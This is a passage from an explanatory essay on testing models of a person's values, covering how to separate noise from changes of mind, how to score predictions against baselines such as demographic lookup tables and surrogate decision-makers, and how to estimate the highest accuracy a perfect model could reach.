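If that is right, the woman may have a settled view and still misreport it fairly often, because her mind wanders or she weighs the details a little differently each time. A tester can't expect to eliminate these errors by improving the questions, and so has to measure them. The rate is also close to that for the controversial kidney pairs, where two answers by the same person would differ roughly 20% of the time.

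### Noise or a change of mind

When the woman picks patient A one week and patient B the next, two answers aren't enough to tell whether she changed her mind or merely wavered. A third answer helps. If her leanings stay the same and each answer is an independent draw from them, then whenever one answer differs from the other two, it is equally likely to be the first, second or third, even if she is much firmer on some questions than on others. A single lasting change of mind can make the first answer differ (A, B, B) or the third (A, A, B), but never the second (A, B, A).

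Suppose a tester asks 100 questions three times each, and the person's three answers don't all match on 30 of them. Noise alone should make the middle answer the odd one out in about 10 of those 30. If that happens in only 3, some of her changes probably lasted. If it happens in 7, that would not be convincing evidence of lasting change, because luck could easily produce that result.

For ratings from a group of people, the standard method is one that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Let *ρ* be the reliability of a question, and let *s*₁₂ and *s*₂₃ be the correlations between people's true views at the first and second interviews and at the second and third. If the errors are independent and the reliability stays constant, the correlations between the recorded answers are

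*r*₁₂ = *ρs*₁₂, *r*₂₃ = *ρs*₂₃, *r*₁₃ = *ρs*₁₂*s*₂₃

and therefore

*ρ* = *r*₁₂*r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Suppose that neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.48. Then the reliability is (0.60 × 0.60)/0.48 = 0.75, and people's true views correlate at 0.8 from one interview to the next. If the first and third interviews also correlated at 0.60, the reliability would be 0.60 and there would be no sign of change. This works because noise lowers every correlation equally, while change accumulates over time and so lowers the correlation more between interviews that are further apart.

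Both methods can go wrong. If the woman gives a mistaken answer in the second interview and repeats it from memory in the third, it looks like a lasting change of mind. A real change that later reverses looks like noise. Hout and Hastings found that questions about unemployment and hours worked seemed less reliable than most other questions about work, which they attribute to the recession of 2007 to 2009. Someone who lost a job and then found another would have seemed inconsistent despite answering truthfully every time.

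For moral judgments, the evidence from three rounds is mixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third week to see whether people had changed their ratings for a reason, arguing that such changes should last. But the odds of crossing the midpoint in the third week were about five times as high for people who had already crossed it once as for those who had not. The researchers concluded that the changes generally did not last.

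That conclusion seems a little too strong. The odds, combined with the overall crossing rates of 14% and then 12%, imply that roughly a third of the people who crossed the midpoint crossed back a week later. If people were only wavering between two sides, about half would have. Some of the changes may therefore have lasted at least a week, although the share would also be lower if some people remembered their second answer or moved to the midpoint itself.

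Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compares two accounts of how opinions change, using 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey's panels. One account is that people keep updating their views in response to new information, and the other is that early experience leaves them with settled dispositions. The pattern was complex but fitted the second account better. If most adults are like this, a tester who sees a changed answer should suspect noise before a real change of view.

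In their kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Two models of the same participant agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs. Some of that disagreement arises because a session has only 60 choices to fit. To see how much, they simulated participants who always followed one strict rule, and found that the session models for these participants agreed about 88% of the time.

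Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 88% as evidence that real participants changed how they made decisions. But their simulated participants answered without noise, and noise alone would make the models differ from session to session. A better comparison would be a simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise. They were also surprised that models of the same person agreed only about 6 percentage points more often than models of different people. That gap probably understates the real difference, because they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave those models far more data.

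Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each of a participant's sessions and compared each pair of models' predictions on 10,000 random kidney decisions. Their measure, model stability, is the agreement between two models, corrected for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. If two models agree on 85% of the decisions and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Wavering would not produce this fall, because it would lower stability equally whether the sessions were two days or eight days apart. Part of the fall may come from people still getting used to the task, since the longest gaps always involve an early session.

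They then divided their 404 participants at the median of response stability and at the median of model stability, which gives four groups:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable responses | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable responses | 55 people | 153 people |

Response stability and model stability mostly go together, as they would if erratic answers made the session models unstable. But 55 participants answered repeated pairs inconsistently even though their session models stayed much the same. They used many features throughout, so their inconsistency looks like noise around a fairly fixed set of priorities. Another 49 answered repeated pairs consistently while their models shifted, and over time they relied more on their most important feature. So did participants whose responses and models were both stable.

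The estimated weights changed a lot between sessions for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures. Their values may have changed, but weights fitted to 60 noisy answers would change a lot even if their values had not.

These differences had a large effect on prediction. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a single GPT-2 model fine-tuned on half of everyone's choices, but that model made more errors than the small networks in every group. Noisy answers make a worse fit likely and also lower the score that even a perfect model could reach, so a higher error rate for inconsistent people doesn't mean that the method suits them badly.

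Accuracy also decayed over time, most clearly for the least consistent participants. In an appendix to the study, the estimated error rate for a model trained on the first session of one of these participants starts at about 24%. If the regression uses the natural logarithm, the rate rises by about 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of questions since training. For the most consistent participants, it starts at about 14% and rises by between 1 and 2 points. With models trained on the second session, however, errors rose faster for the most consistent group than for the least consistent one.

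Over two weeks, these models lost a few percentage points to drift, while the gap between consistent and inconsistent people was about 10 points from the start. For a model meant to be used within days of the interview, noise is therefore the main concern. Two weeks is too short to say much about a model that someone will rely on for years.

We cannot tell from choices alone why a person's answers changed, even when the timing suggests that the change was real. Someone who comes to rely on one feature may be tired and taking a shortcut, or may have worked out what they care about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that a model should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but the recorded choices look the same. Similarly, someone who alternates between two patients may be careless, or may think the patients have equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person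 who thinks the claims are equal has a consistent policy, although their answers vary.

Asking people for their reasons has limited value. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one case after thinking about it or discussing it. Some of them had not changed any rating, and this group made fewer than a fifth of all the changes. Keswani and colleagues asked people who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. Those with the most consistent answers gave the least accurate accounts, apparently because they named more features than they had used.

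More directly, the tester can show the woman her two conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. If she prefers the later answer and can say what changed her mind, the tester has some evidence of a real change. If she has no preference, or cannot believe that she gave one of the answers, the conflict is more likely due to noise or indifference.

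## Scoring the predictions against simple baselines

After the retest, the tester can run the model on the held-out choices and score its predictions in several ways. The same predictions can do well on one measure and poorly on another. The tester also has to score much simpler predictions in the same ways, because many of a person's answers are easy to guess.

### What each score rewards

The simplest score is the share of predictions that exactly match the person's answers. It suits choices between two patients, but it is harsh on a rating scale because a prediction one point off counts the same as one five points off. It also leaves out the model's confidence in each prediction.

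Closeness gives partial credit for near misses:

closeness = 1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale)

The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and answer. Dividing it by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy score. On a scale from 1 to 7 the range is 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answers 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the later version of their mega-study, uses this score and calls it individual-level accuracy.

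Scoring by closeness favors predictions near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale, random guesses score 0.67 on average, and always predicting the midpoint scores 0.75. A model that is "75% accurate" in this sense may therefore be using no information about the people it predicts.

The tester can also use the same correlation as in a retest, this time between predictions and answers. For predictions *x* and answers *y*, with averages x̄ and ȳ,

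*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √(Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²)

Since correlation ignores the overall level, predictions that are all two points too high still score 1.

The remaining two scores need the model to state probabilities. Let *p* be the probability it gives to some event, such as the woman choosing patient A, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = mean of (*p* − *o*)²

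log score = mean of −ln(the probability the model gave to what she actually did)

Lower is better on both the Brier score and the log score. When there are two options, a model that always assigns 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69.

In this invented example, a woman rates five statements from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more counts as agreeing. The model predicts her rating and the probability that she agrees.

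| Statement | Her rating | Predicted rating | Exact match | Closeness | Stated probability of agreeing | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | no | 0.8 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | 1.0 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | no | 0.8 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | no | 0.2 | 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | 1.0 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 40% | 0.76 | | 0.26 | 0.87 |

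The correlation between the two columns of ratings is 0.34. Depending on the measure, the same five predictions are 40% accurate, 76% accurate, or slightly worse than predicting 50% every time. The poor probability scores come from one confident mistake, on statement 4. If the model had assigned 75% to that prediction instead of 95%, its average Brier score would have been 0.20 and its average log score 0.55, both better than the scores for predicting 50%. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model had assigned 100%, the log score would have been infinite, but the Brier score for that statement could not have exceeded 1.

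Both probability scores reward honesty about uncertainty. Suppose the woman would agree with a statement with probability *q*, and the model states *p*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right is zero only when the model's prediction *p* equals *q*. The second comes from her own inconsistency, and no model can remove it. The log score is also lowest, on average, when *p* = *q*. Exact matching lacks this property because it depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls.

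The best prediction can also depend on how it is scored. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she would rate an act 1, a 30% chance that she would rate it 3, and a 30% chance that she would rate it 4. To get the most exact matches, the model should predict 1. To minimize the average error, it should predict 3, which is off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.5 for a prediction of 1. If a tester asks a language model for her most likely answer but scores it on closeness, the model can lose points even when it correctly gives the answer the tester asked for.

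### Two kinds of correlation

A tester who has models of several people can calculate a correlation in two ways. One takes a single person and compares predictions with answers across questions. The other takes a single question and compares them across people. Suppose three people rate three acts from 1 to 7, and a "model" predicts the average rating for everybody:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Correlation with the averages |
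|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Ben | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 2 | |

This prediction does extremely well across questions for all three people, because they all think better of act 1 than of act 3. But it gives Anna, Ben and Carla the same rating for act 1, so it cannot show that Ben approves most and Carla least. The formula for the correlation across people then divides zero by zero, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero.

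The tester should take the averages from a separate group of people. If the tester instead tries to be fairer by leaving each person's own rating out of the average used to predict it, Ben gets the lowest prediction for act 1 because he gave the highest rating. The correlation across people is then exactly −1 on every question.

This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two largest studies of language-model twins. Park and colleagues correlated across questions for each participant and reported a much higher figure than Peng and colleagues, who correlated across participants for each outcome. Peng and colleagues argue that social scientists more often want to know which people are more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product, which only the correlation across participants measures.

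Correlation across people can also improve while the predictions get no closer to the truth. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both misses each rating by one point. Predicting 3 and 5 does too, but it puts the two people in the right order. In their data on this question, giving the model all the available information about each person, instead of only demographics, raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but closeness only from 0.892 to 0.907.

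A tester who models only one woman can compute only the correlation across questions, which can be inflated by simply predicting the average answer to each question. The tester can partly fix this by subtracting those averages from both her answers and the predictions before correlating them.

### Baselines, from easy to hard

Random guessing is the easiest baseline to beat. It gets half of all two-way choices right and a fifth of answers on a five-point scale. Beating it shows only that the model's predictions reflect something about how people answer.

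Always predicting the most common answer to each question is a harder baseline to beat, and it still uses no information about the person. If nobody else has answered the same questions, a language model given no information about the person can guess the typical answer. Its guess may be wrong, which makes this version easier to beat.

The next baseline uses demographics. Its simplest version is a lookup table like the one Chen, Zhu and Zheng built for General Social Survey questions in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). The table predicts that a respondent will give the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 such people, it matches only on education and race, and if there are still too few, it uses the most common answer overall.

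"Demographics" can cover politics and religion. Chen and colleagues include political views, and the 14 items in the Columbia study include party, ideology and religious attendance. For a moral question, those items are a short summary of the person's values. A model that only ties with this baseline may therefore have captured some information about the person, but a two-minute form would have provided the same information.

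A shuffle test checks more directly whether a value model describes its own person in particular. The tester scores models built in the same way for other people on the woman's choices. With a language model, this only requires swapping the interview transcript. If her own model gets 78 out of 100 and the others average 74, only four points come from knowing her in particular. The others may well score that high, since models of different participants in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues agreed with each other surprisingly often.

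The shuffle test works even when only one person is being studied. Suppose the tester scores that person's model and the models of 99 strangers on her held-out choices. If her model contained nothing specific to her, it would be about equally likely to finish in any place, so it would come first only about once in 100 tests. One stranger is not enough, because the model of someone with very typical views predicts almost everybody fairly well. Choosing strangers of the same age, sex and politics makes the test harder, because their models gain the same accuracy from demographics as hers does.

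A statistical model trained on other people's answers is usually even harder to beat. It requires data from many people who answered both the input questions and the test question. From these it learns, for example, that people who favour the death penalty and rarely attend church tend to give a certain answer to the test question. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a language model, which can also make predictions for questions that nobody has answered before. But when those answers exist, the comparison shows how much of the available information the language model leaves unused.

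### Prediction by someone who knows the person

The predictions of a spouse or close friend seem like the hardest baseline to beat. The best evidence on their accuracy comes from medicine, where relatives often have to decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. In much of the United States, the law requires these surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as being resuscitated after months in a coma, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient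 did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the patient, not even age. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterward, and that they don't want it otherwise. They took this rule from surveys of the American public. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

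These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates scored ten points higher on them than in the whole review. Some gave no numerical prognosis, so the researchers had to decide whether the description sounded hopeful. Relatives may know some particular things about the patient and still only tie because they get others wrong, for instance by assuming that the patient wants what they would want themselves.

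*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, allows a clearer comparison because it gives the counts behind its percentages. Across four scenarios, surrogates in 200 pairs correctly predicted the patients' choices 76.5% of the time. In the first scenario, a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates were right 96% of the time, but always predicting the drug would have been right 97.5% of the time. Always predicting the patients' most common choice would also have been more accurate than the surrogates in the second scenario (90.5% versus 87%) and the third (78.5% versus 74%). In the fourth, which offered a place in a clinical trial, the surrogates did no better than chance. Kappa was between −0.02 and 0.18.

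It is less clear whether talking helps. Shalowitz and colleagues report that discussing the patient's wishes did not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, an article on older couples, also concludes that such talks may do little except reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which compiles studies with a median agreement of 71%, includes two exceptions. In Sulmasy's 1994 study, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average, though this may partly reflect closer relationships, since the study did not assign anyone to have the discussion. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team.

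Researchers have only recently begun testing software that predicts patients' wishes. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained machine-learning models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. According to the podcast Code & Cure, such a model might predict wishes about resuscitation better than a partner does. Unlike a language model given an interview, these statistical models are trained on data from other people.

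*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* tested the language model GPT-4 on individual decisions about accepting a kidney transplant. The researchers generated the choices of its 605 synthetic patients from a statistical model fitted to real patients. The test can therefore show whether GPT-4 recovers the statistical model's patterns, but a real patient may depart from them.

For the woman with the kidney cases, a tester can ask her partner or a friend to predict the same 100 held-out choices. The medical studies suggest that the partner's predictions may be easier to beat than the majority's answer, so the tester should report both baselines.

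### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues at Columbia University applied several of these baselines to the same people. The twins were based on an existing panel's answers to 500 questions, given over four sessions that took about two and a half hours in total. Of these questions, 279 were about personality, and some came from classic experiments on biased judgment.

The researchers then invited the panel to 19 new studies, which they had registered in advance, with 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. In total, 1,784 people took part in at least one. For each participant, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all of the person's earlier answers and had it answer the new questions as that person. They repeated this with only the 14 demographic items, and again with no personal information at all:

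| Information used | Closeness | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1 with an empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The empty persona alone achieves 88% of the twins' advantage over random answers. Adding the other 486 answers to the demographic version increased its closeness by 0.002, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37). The added answers improved the correlation, but its average of about 0.2 is low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The empty persona's correlation is above zero only because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

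Other settings made little difference. Setting GPT-4.1 to always give its most probable answer produced the best correlation, 0.232, with a closeness of 0.752. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel did no better overall. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

Part of the problem was that the twins' answers were too close to what the language model would have said anyway. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic version's and 0.175 from the empty persona's, but by 0.252 from the person's own. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

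Peng and colleagues propose matching the human spread as a benchmark for progress. That makes sense for simulating a population, but it is the wrong target for predicting individuals. If twins and people have the same average, and their answers have standard deviations *s*ₜ and *s*ₚ, the mean squared error is

*s*ₚ² + *s*ₜ² − 2*rs*ₚ*s*ₜ

which is smallest when *s*ₜ = *rs*ₚ. With a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions vary only a fifth as much as people's answers do. Twins that varied as much as people would have an error of 1.6*s*ₚ², worse than the *s*ₚ² from predicting the average for everyone. Developers first have to raise the correlation, and only then does more variation help.

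The twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views than for those at the extremes. Language models may represent moderates better, but part of the difference may come from scoring accuracy by closeness, since a prediction near the middle of the scale is never far from the answer of someone who also answers near the middle.

The 500 answers may also contain too little information about the new questions. To check, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, on other participants' answers to each new question, using the 106 outcomes with enough participants. Even after training on 650 people, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins reached the same correlation as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, but for closeness they only matched one trained on about 75. So a twin can save a researcher from running a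 small survey, and a better language model given the same 500 answers might not do much better than the twin. Participants' own inconsistency also limits every method in this comparison.

*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The main figures barely changed from the first preprint, and the abstract that The Living Library reproduces still gives an average correlation of 0.20. The first title mentioned strengths and opportunities as well as weaknesses, but the later text and the press release, Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, concentrate on five ways in which twins distort people's answers.

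Park and colleagues have since run the Columbia checks on their own simulations and got a better result. Simulations built from interviews or survey answers agreed with the participants 70 to 73% of the time, more often than they agreed with the base model. Richer information may be one reason, but the test questions were also much closer to the input. It is easier to predict a person's answer to a General Social Survey question from their other answers to that survey than to predict their reaction to a new experiment from a personality test.

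### Language models against a table of demographics

Chen and colleagues tested the demographic baseline in July 2026 with four language models, ten General Social Survey questions and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. Each model saw a respondent's demographics and either gave one answer or stated a probability for every option. The lookup table learned from half of the survey's respondents, and the researchers tested everything on people from the other half. These are the percentages of exact matches:

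| | US attitudes, one answer | US attitudes, probabilities | World values, one answer | World values, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 50.9 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 58.2 | 24.9 | 26.7 |
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 58.9 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

No language model beat the table. On the American questions, a logistic regression on the same demographics did better than everything else, with 62.2%.

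The gap between the language models and the table remains under other ways of scoring, as Chen and colleagues write, but it shrinks a great deal on the world values questions. When the models gave one answer, they were 14 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table, but their answers were only slightly further from the truth, by 1.83 to 2.05 scale points on average compared with the table's 1.74. On the same questions, Sonnet's log score was 1.88 and the table's was 1.85, so Sonnet typically gave the true answer about 97% as much probability as the table did. One likely reason the gap is larger for accuracy is that many respondents choose the end of a ten-point scale, for instance to say that dodging a fare is never justifiable. The table's predictions reflect this pattern in the data, while a language model that predicts 2 or 3 is close but gets no exact match.

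The table also had the advantage of thousands of real answers to the test questions, while the language models had only their general training. The comparison is therefore a good reason to use survey data where it exists. It provides little evidence about how well language models would predict answers to questions nobody has asked, or how well they would do with a two-hour interview to work from.

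The benchmark shows one way a demographic prompt can mislead a language model. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A value model that learns from an interview how someone votes may make the same mistake and predict a stereotype of that party's voters.

Unusable responses can also distort the score. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 8B for probabilities on the world values questions, 85% of its responses were unusable, and the 18.2% accuracy in the table covers only the rest. If the unusable responses count as wrong answers, accuracy falls to about 3%. A tester should decide how to count them before seeing the results.

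Small changes to the prompt also affect the results. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' single-answer predictions on the American questions, compared with 1 to 3% when the researchers ran the same prompt twice. The reversal raised Haiku's accuracy from 58.7% to 60.6%, moving it from just below the lookup table to just above. A tester comparing a model of one woman's values with a baseline a few points away should average the scores over several orderings.

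## The highest score a perfect model could reach

The tester now has scores for the model and several baselines, but still needs the ceiling. As with the choice among credit cards, a model can match the woman's answers more often than she repeats them, so her test-retest agreement can't serve as the ceiling.

### Why agreement is usually too low

Suppose that on one pair of patients she picks A with probability *p*, independently each time. Two of her answers match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

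*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If a person independently picks one of two options with probability *p* each time she is asked, a model that always predicts the likelier option is right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). When *p* = 0.8, the model is right 80% of the time, but two of her answers to the same question match only 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. The model scores higher because its prediction is always her usual choice, while either of her two answers can depart from it.

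The same holds for questions with more options. If she chooses the options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, …, two of her answers match with probability *p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …. Each term is a probability multiplied by itself, so it is no larger than that probability multiplied by the largest one. The probabilities add to 1, so the sum cannot exceed the largest probability, which is the best model's score. For someone who picks three options 50, 30 and 20% of the time, agreement is 38% and the ceiling is 50%. The two are equal only if she always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give each of the answers she ever gives.

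### From average agreement to a range

Asking each question twice lets a tester estimate the average agreement *a* across all questions, but not *p* for any single question. For yes/no questions, *a* is enough to derive a range for the ceiling. The derivation below assumes that each answer is an independent draw, that the person's probability of saying yes to a given question stays the same between sessions, and that the repeated questions are typical of the held-out ones.

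Let *m* be the probability of her likelier answer to one question. Her agreement on that question is *m*² + (1 − *m*)², and solving for *m* gives

*m* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is the average of *m* over all the questions. Plotted against agreement, *m* follows a curve that flattens as it rises, so for a given average agreement the ceiling is highest when she is equally uncertain about every question. It is lowest when she is certain about some questions and tosses a coin on the rest, because in those two cases *m* equals agreement, and everywhere in between it is larger. Therefore

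*a* ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

A perfect model can score differently for the same value of *a*, the person's agreement with herself. If she is certain about 65% of the questions and tosses a coin on the other 35%, *a* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825. A perfect model also scores 0.825, since it can do no better than chance on the coin tosses. But if she gives her usual answer to every question about 90% of the time, *a* is again 0.825 and a perfect model scores about 0.90.

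| Average agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.050 |
| 82.5% | 82.5% | 90% | 0.088 |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 0.150 |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 0.200 |

The last column gives single values instead of ranges because the best expected Brier score for a question is *p*(1 − *p*), which is exactly half the probability that two answers to it differ. The average over all questions is therefore (1 − *a*)/2, however her uncertainty is spread across them. If the model states probabilities, the tester can avoid the range by using the Brier score.

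The ceiling on accuracy tends to be near the top of the range unless she is almost evenly split on many of the questions. Suppose she gives her usual answer 99% of the time on half the pairs and 87% on the other half, which is roughly what Boerstler and colleagues found for easy and divisive kidney pairs. Her agreement with herself is then about 87.7%, which allows a ceiling between 87.7% and 93.4%, and the actual ceiling is 93%.

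To find out how many questions are near coin tosses for her, the tester has to ask each one at least four times. Three answers aren't enough, because under these assumptions the average agreement already determines how often all three will match. Four answers can split two against two. With an agreement of 82.5%, about 13 questions in 100 should split this way if she is certain about some questions and effectively tosses a coin on the rest, but fewer than 5 in 100 if she is equally uncertain about all of them.

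When questions have more than two options, the lower limit is still *a* and the upper limit rises to √*a*. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, participants gave the same answers to 79.5% of the General Social Survey questions two weeks later. Under the assumptions above, a perfect model could have scored between 79.5% and 89%.

Because the ceiling varies from question to question, a model will score lower on questions that people answer inconsistently, even if it captures their views equally well on every question. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports this pattern for 68 questions from the panel behind the Columbia twins, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between the language model's accuracy and the consistency of people's answers. The paper suggests that ambiguous wording makes a question hard for both people and the model,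 but some of the correlation would appear even if the wording gave the model no difficulty, because inconsistent answers are harder to match.

### Correlation and explained variance

The psychologist Charles Spearman published the corresponding rule for correlations in 1904. Researchers call it the correction for attenuation, because noise attenuates, or weakens, a correlation. Suppose each rating is the sum of the person's stable view and some noise, and that the noise has nothing to do with the view or with the model's predictions. Let *ρ* be the reliability, which the retest correlation estimates. Then

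correlation of predictions with answers = correlation of predictions with stable views × √*ρ*

A perfect model predicts the stable views exactly, so its correlation with them is 1 and the ceiling is √*ρ*. With a retest correlation of 0.76, the ceiling is about 0.87. The share of variance a model explains is the square of its correlation, so the ceiling for explained variance is the retest correlation itself, 0.76. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) also uses a ceiling on explained variance, which it sets at the stable share of the variance in its data (61.2%).

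These figures are easy to mix up. A perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.87 and an explained variance of 0.76, so comparing a model's correlation with 0.76 is too lenient, and comparing its explained variance with 0.87 is too strict.

Spearman's rule also works in reverse. Dividing a model's correlation by √*ρ* estimates how closely its predictions follow the person's stable views. Since a language model may itself answer differently from one run to the next, a tester can remove its noise as well, by dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. Park and colleagues did this for their best prompted simulation, which used both the interview and the survey answers:

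| | Participants' retest correlation | Simulation with participants, uncorrected | Corrected on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with ordered answers | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The simulation must have answered almost identically on each run, because correcting for the participants' noise alone would raise 0.64 to about 0.73. The corrected figures estimate how well the simulation tracks something nobody observes directly. If the tester underestimates the reliability, the corrected correlation is too high and can even exceed 1.

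### The "magic barrier" in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts how much someone will like films or products they haven't tried, so it models that person's preferences. Developers of these systems found early on that there is a limit to how accurate the predictions can be. In *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) collected film ratings by email from 291 people and predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Six weeks after the first ratings, they asked 100 early users to rate the same films again.

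Only 22 volunteers gave second ratings, and Hill and colleagues discarded three of them because their second ratings matched the first perfectly and were evidently copies. The remaining 19 had a retest correlation of 0.83, and the researchers took its square root, 0.91, as the ceiling. Their best method reached 0.62 on held-out ratings, while the ratings of two well-known film critics reached only 0.22. A ceiling based on 19 volunteers is very rough, but their conclusion that there was still a lot of room for improvement would hold unless the ceiling was far too high.

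Nine years later, *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) reported that many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and that older ones did about as well when properly tuned. It speculated that the field might be reaching a "magic barrier", beyond which people's natural variability prevents better predictions.

Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier for root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. The best possible recommender predicts the average rating that each person would give each film if asked many times. Its remaining error comes entirely from noise:

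barrier = √(average variance of a person's repeated ratings of the same film)

To estimate the barrier, the researchers used 6,299 new ratings that 306 users of Moviepilot, a commercial film site, gave to films they had already rated. They argue that any improvement beyond the barrier probably comes from fitting noise in the ratings.

This procedure underestimates the barrier when each film has only two ratings. If someone rates a film 6 and later 8, each rating is one point from the average of 7, so the procedure records a variance of 1. But the average of two ratings always lies halfway between them, which makes both look closer to the person's true view than they usually are. A tester who retests a person only once should instead use half the squared difference, which is an unbiased estimate of the variance and equals 2 here. The true barrier is therefore about 1.4 times the estimate (the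 square root of 2), and a recommender that seems to have room for improvement may have much less.

The barrier also differs from person to person. Said and Bellogín found it was lower for users who gave similar ratings to films with similar features, and recommenders made smaller errors for these users. In principle, this offers a way to estimate someone's ceiling without a retest. But they could check this method against repeat ratings on only one site. Also, a person who loves some westerns and hates others may still have a stable opinion of each film.

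Even a well-measured ceiling is only an average. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers several times, then scored three recommenders against each round of ratings. Only 35% of the people always gave the same rating, and the recommenders' ranking changed from round to round, even though one of them was the best possible recommender. A value model's score can vary in the same way. If the woman gives her usual answer 80% of the time to each of 100 held-out questions, a perfect model's score has a standard deviation of 4 points. It could easily get 76 or 84, so a score slightly above the ceiling doesn't mean the tester made a mistake.

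### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

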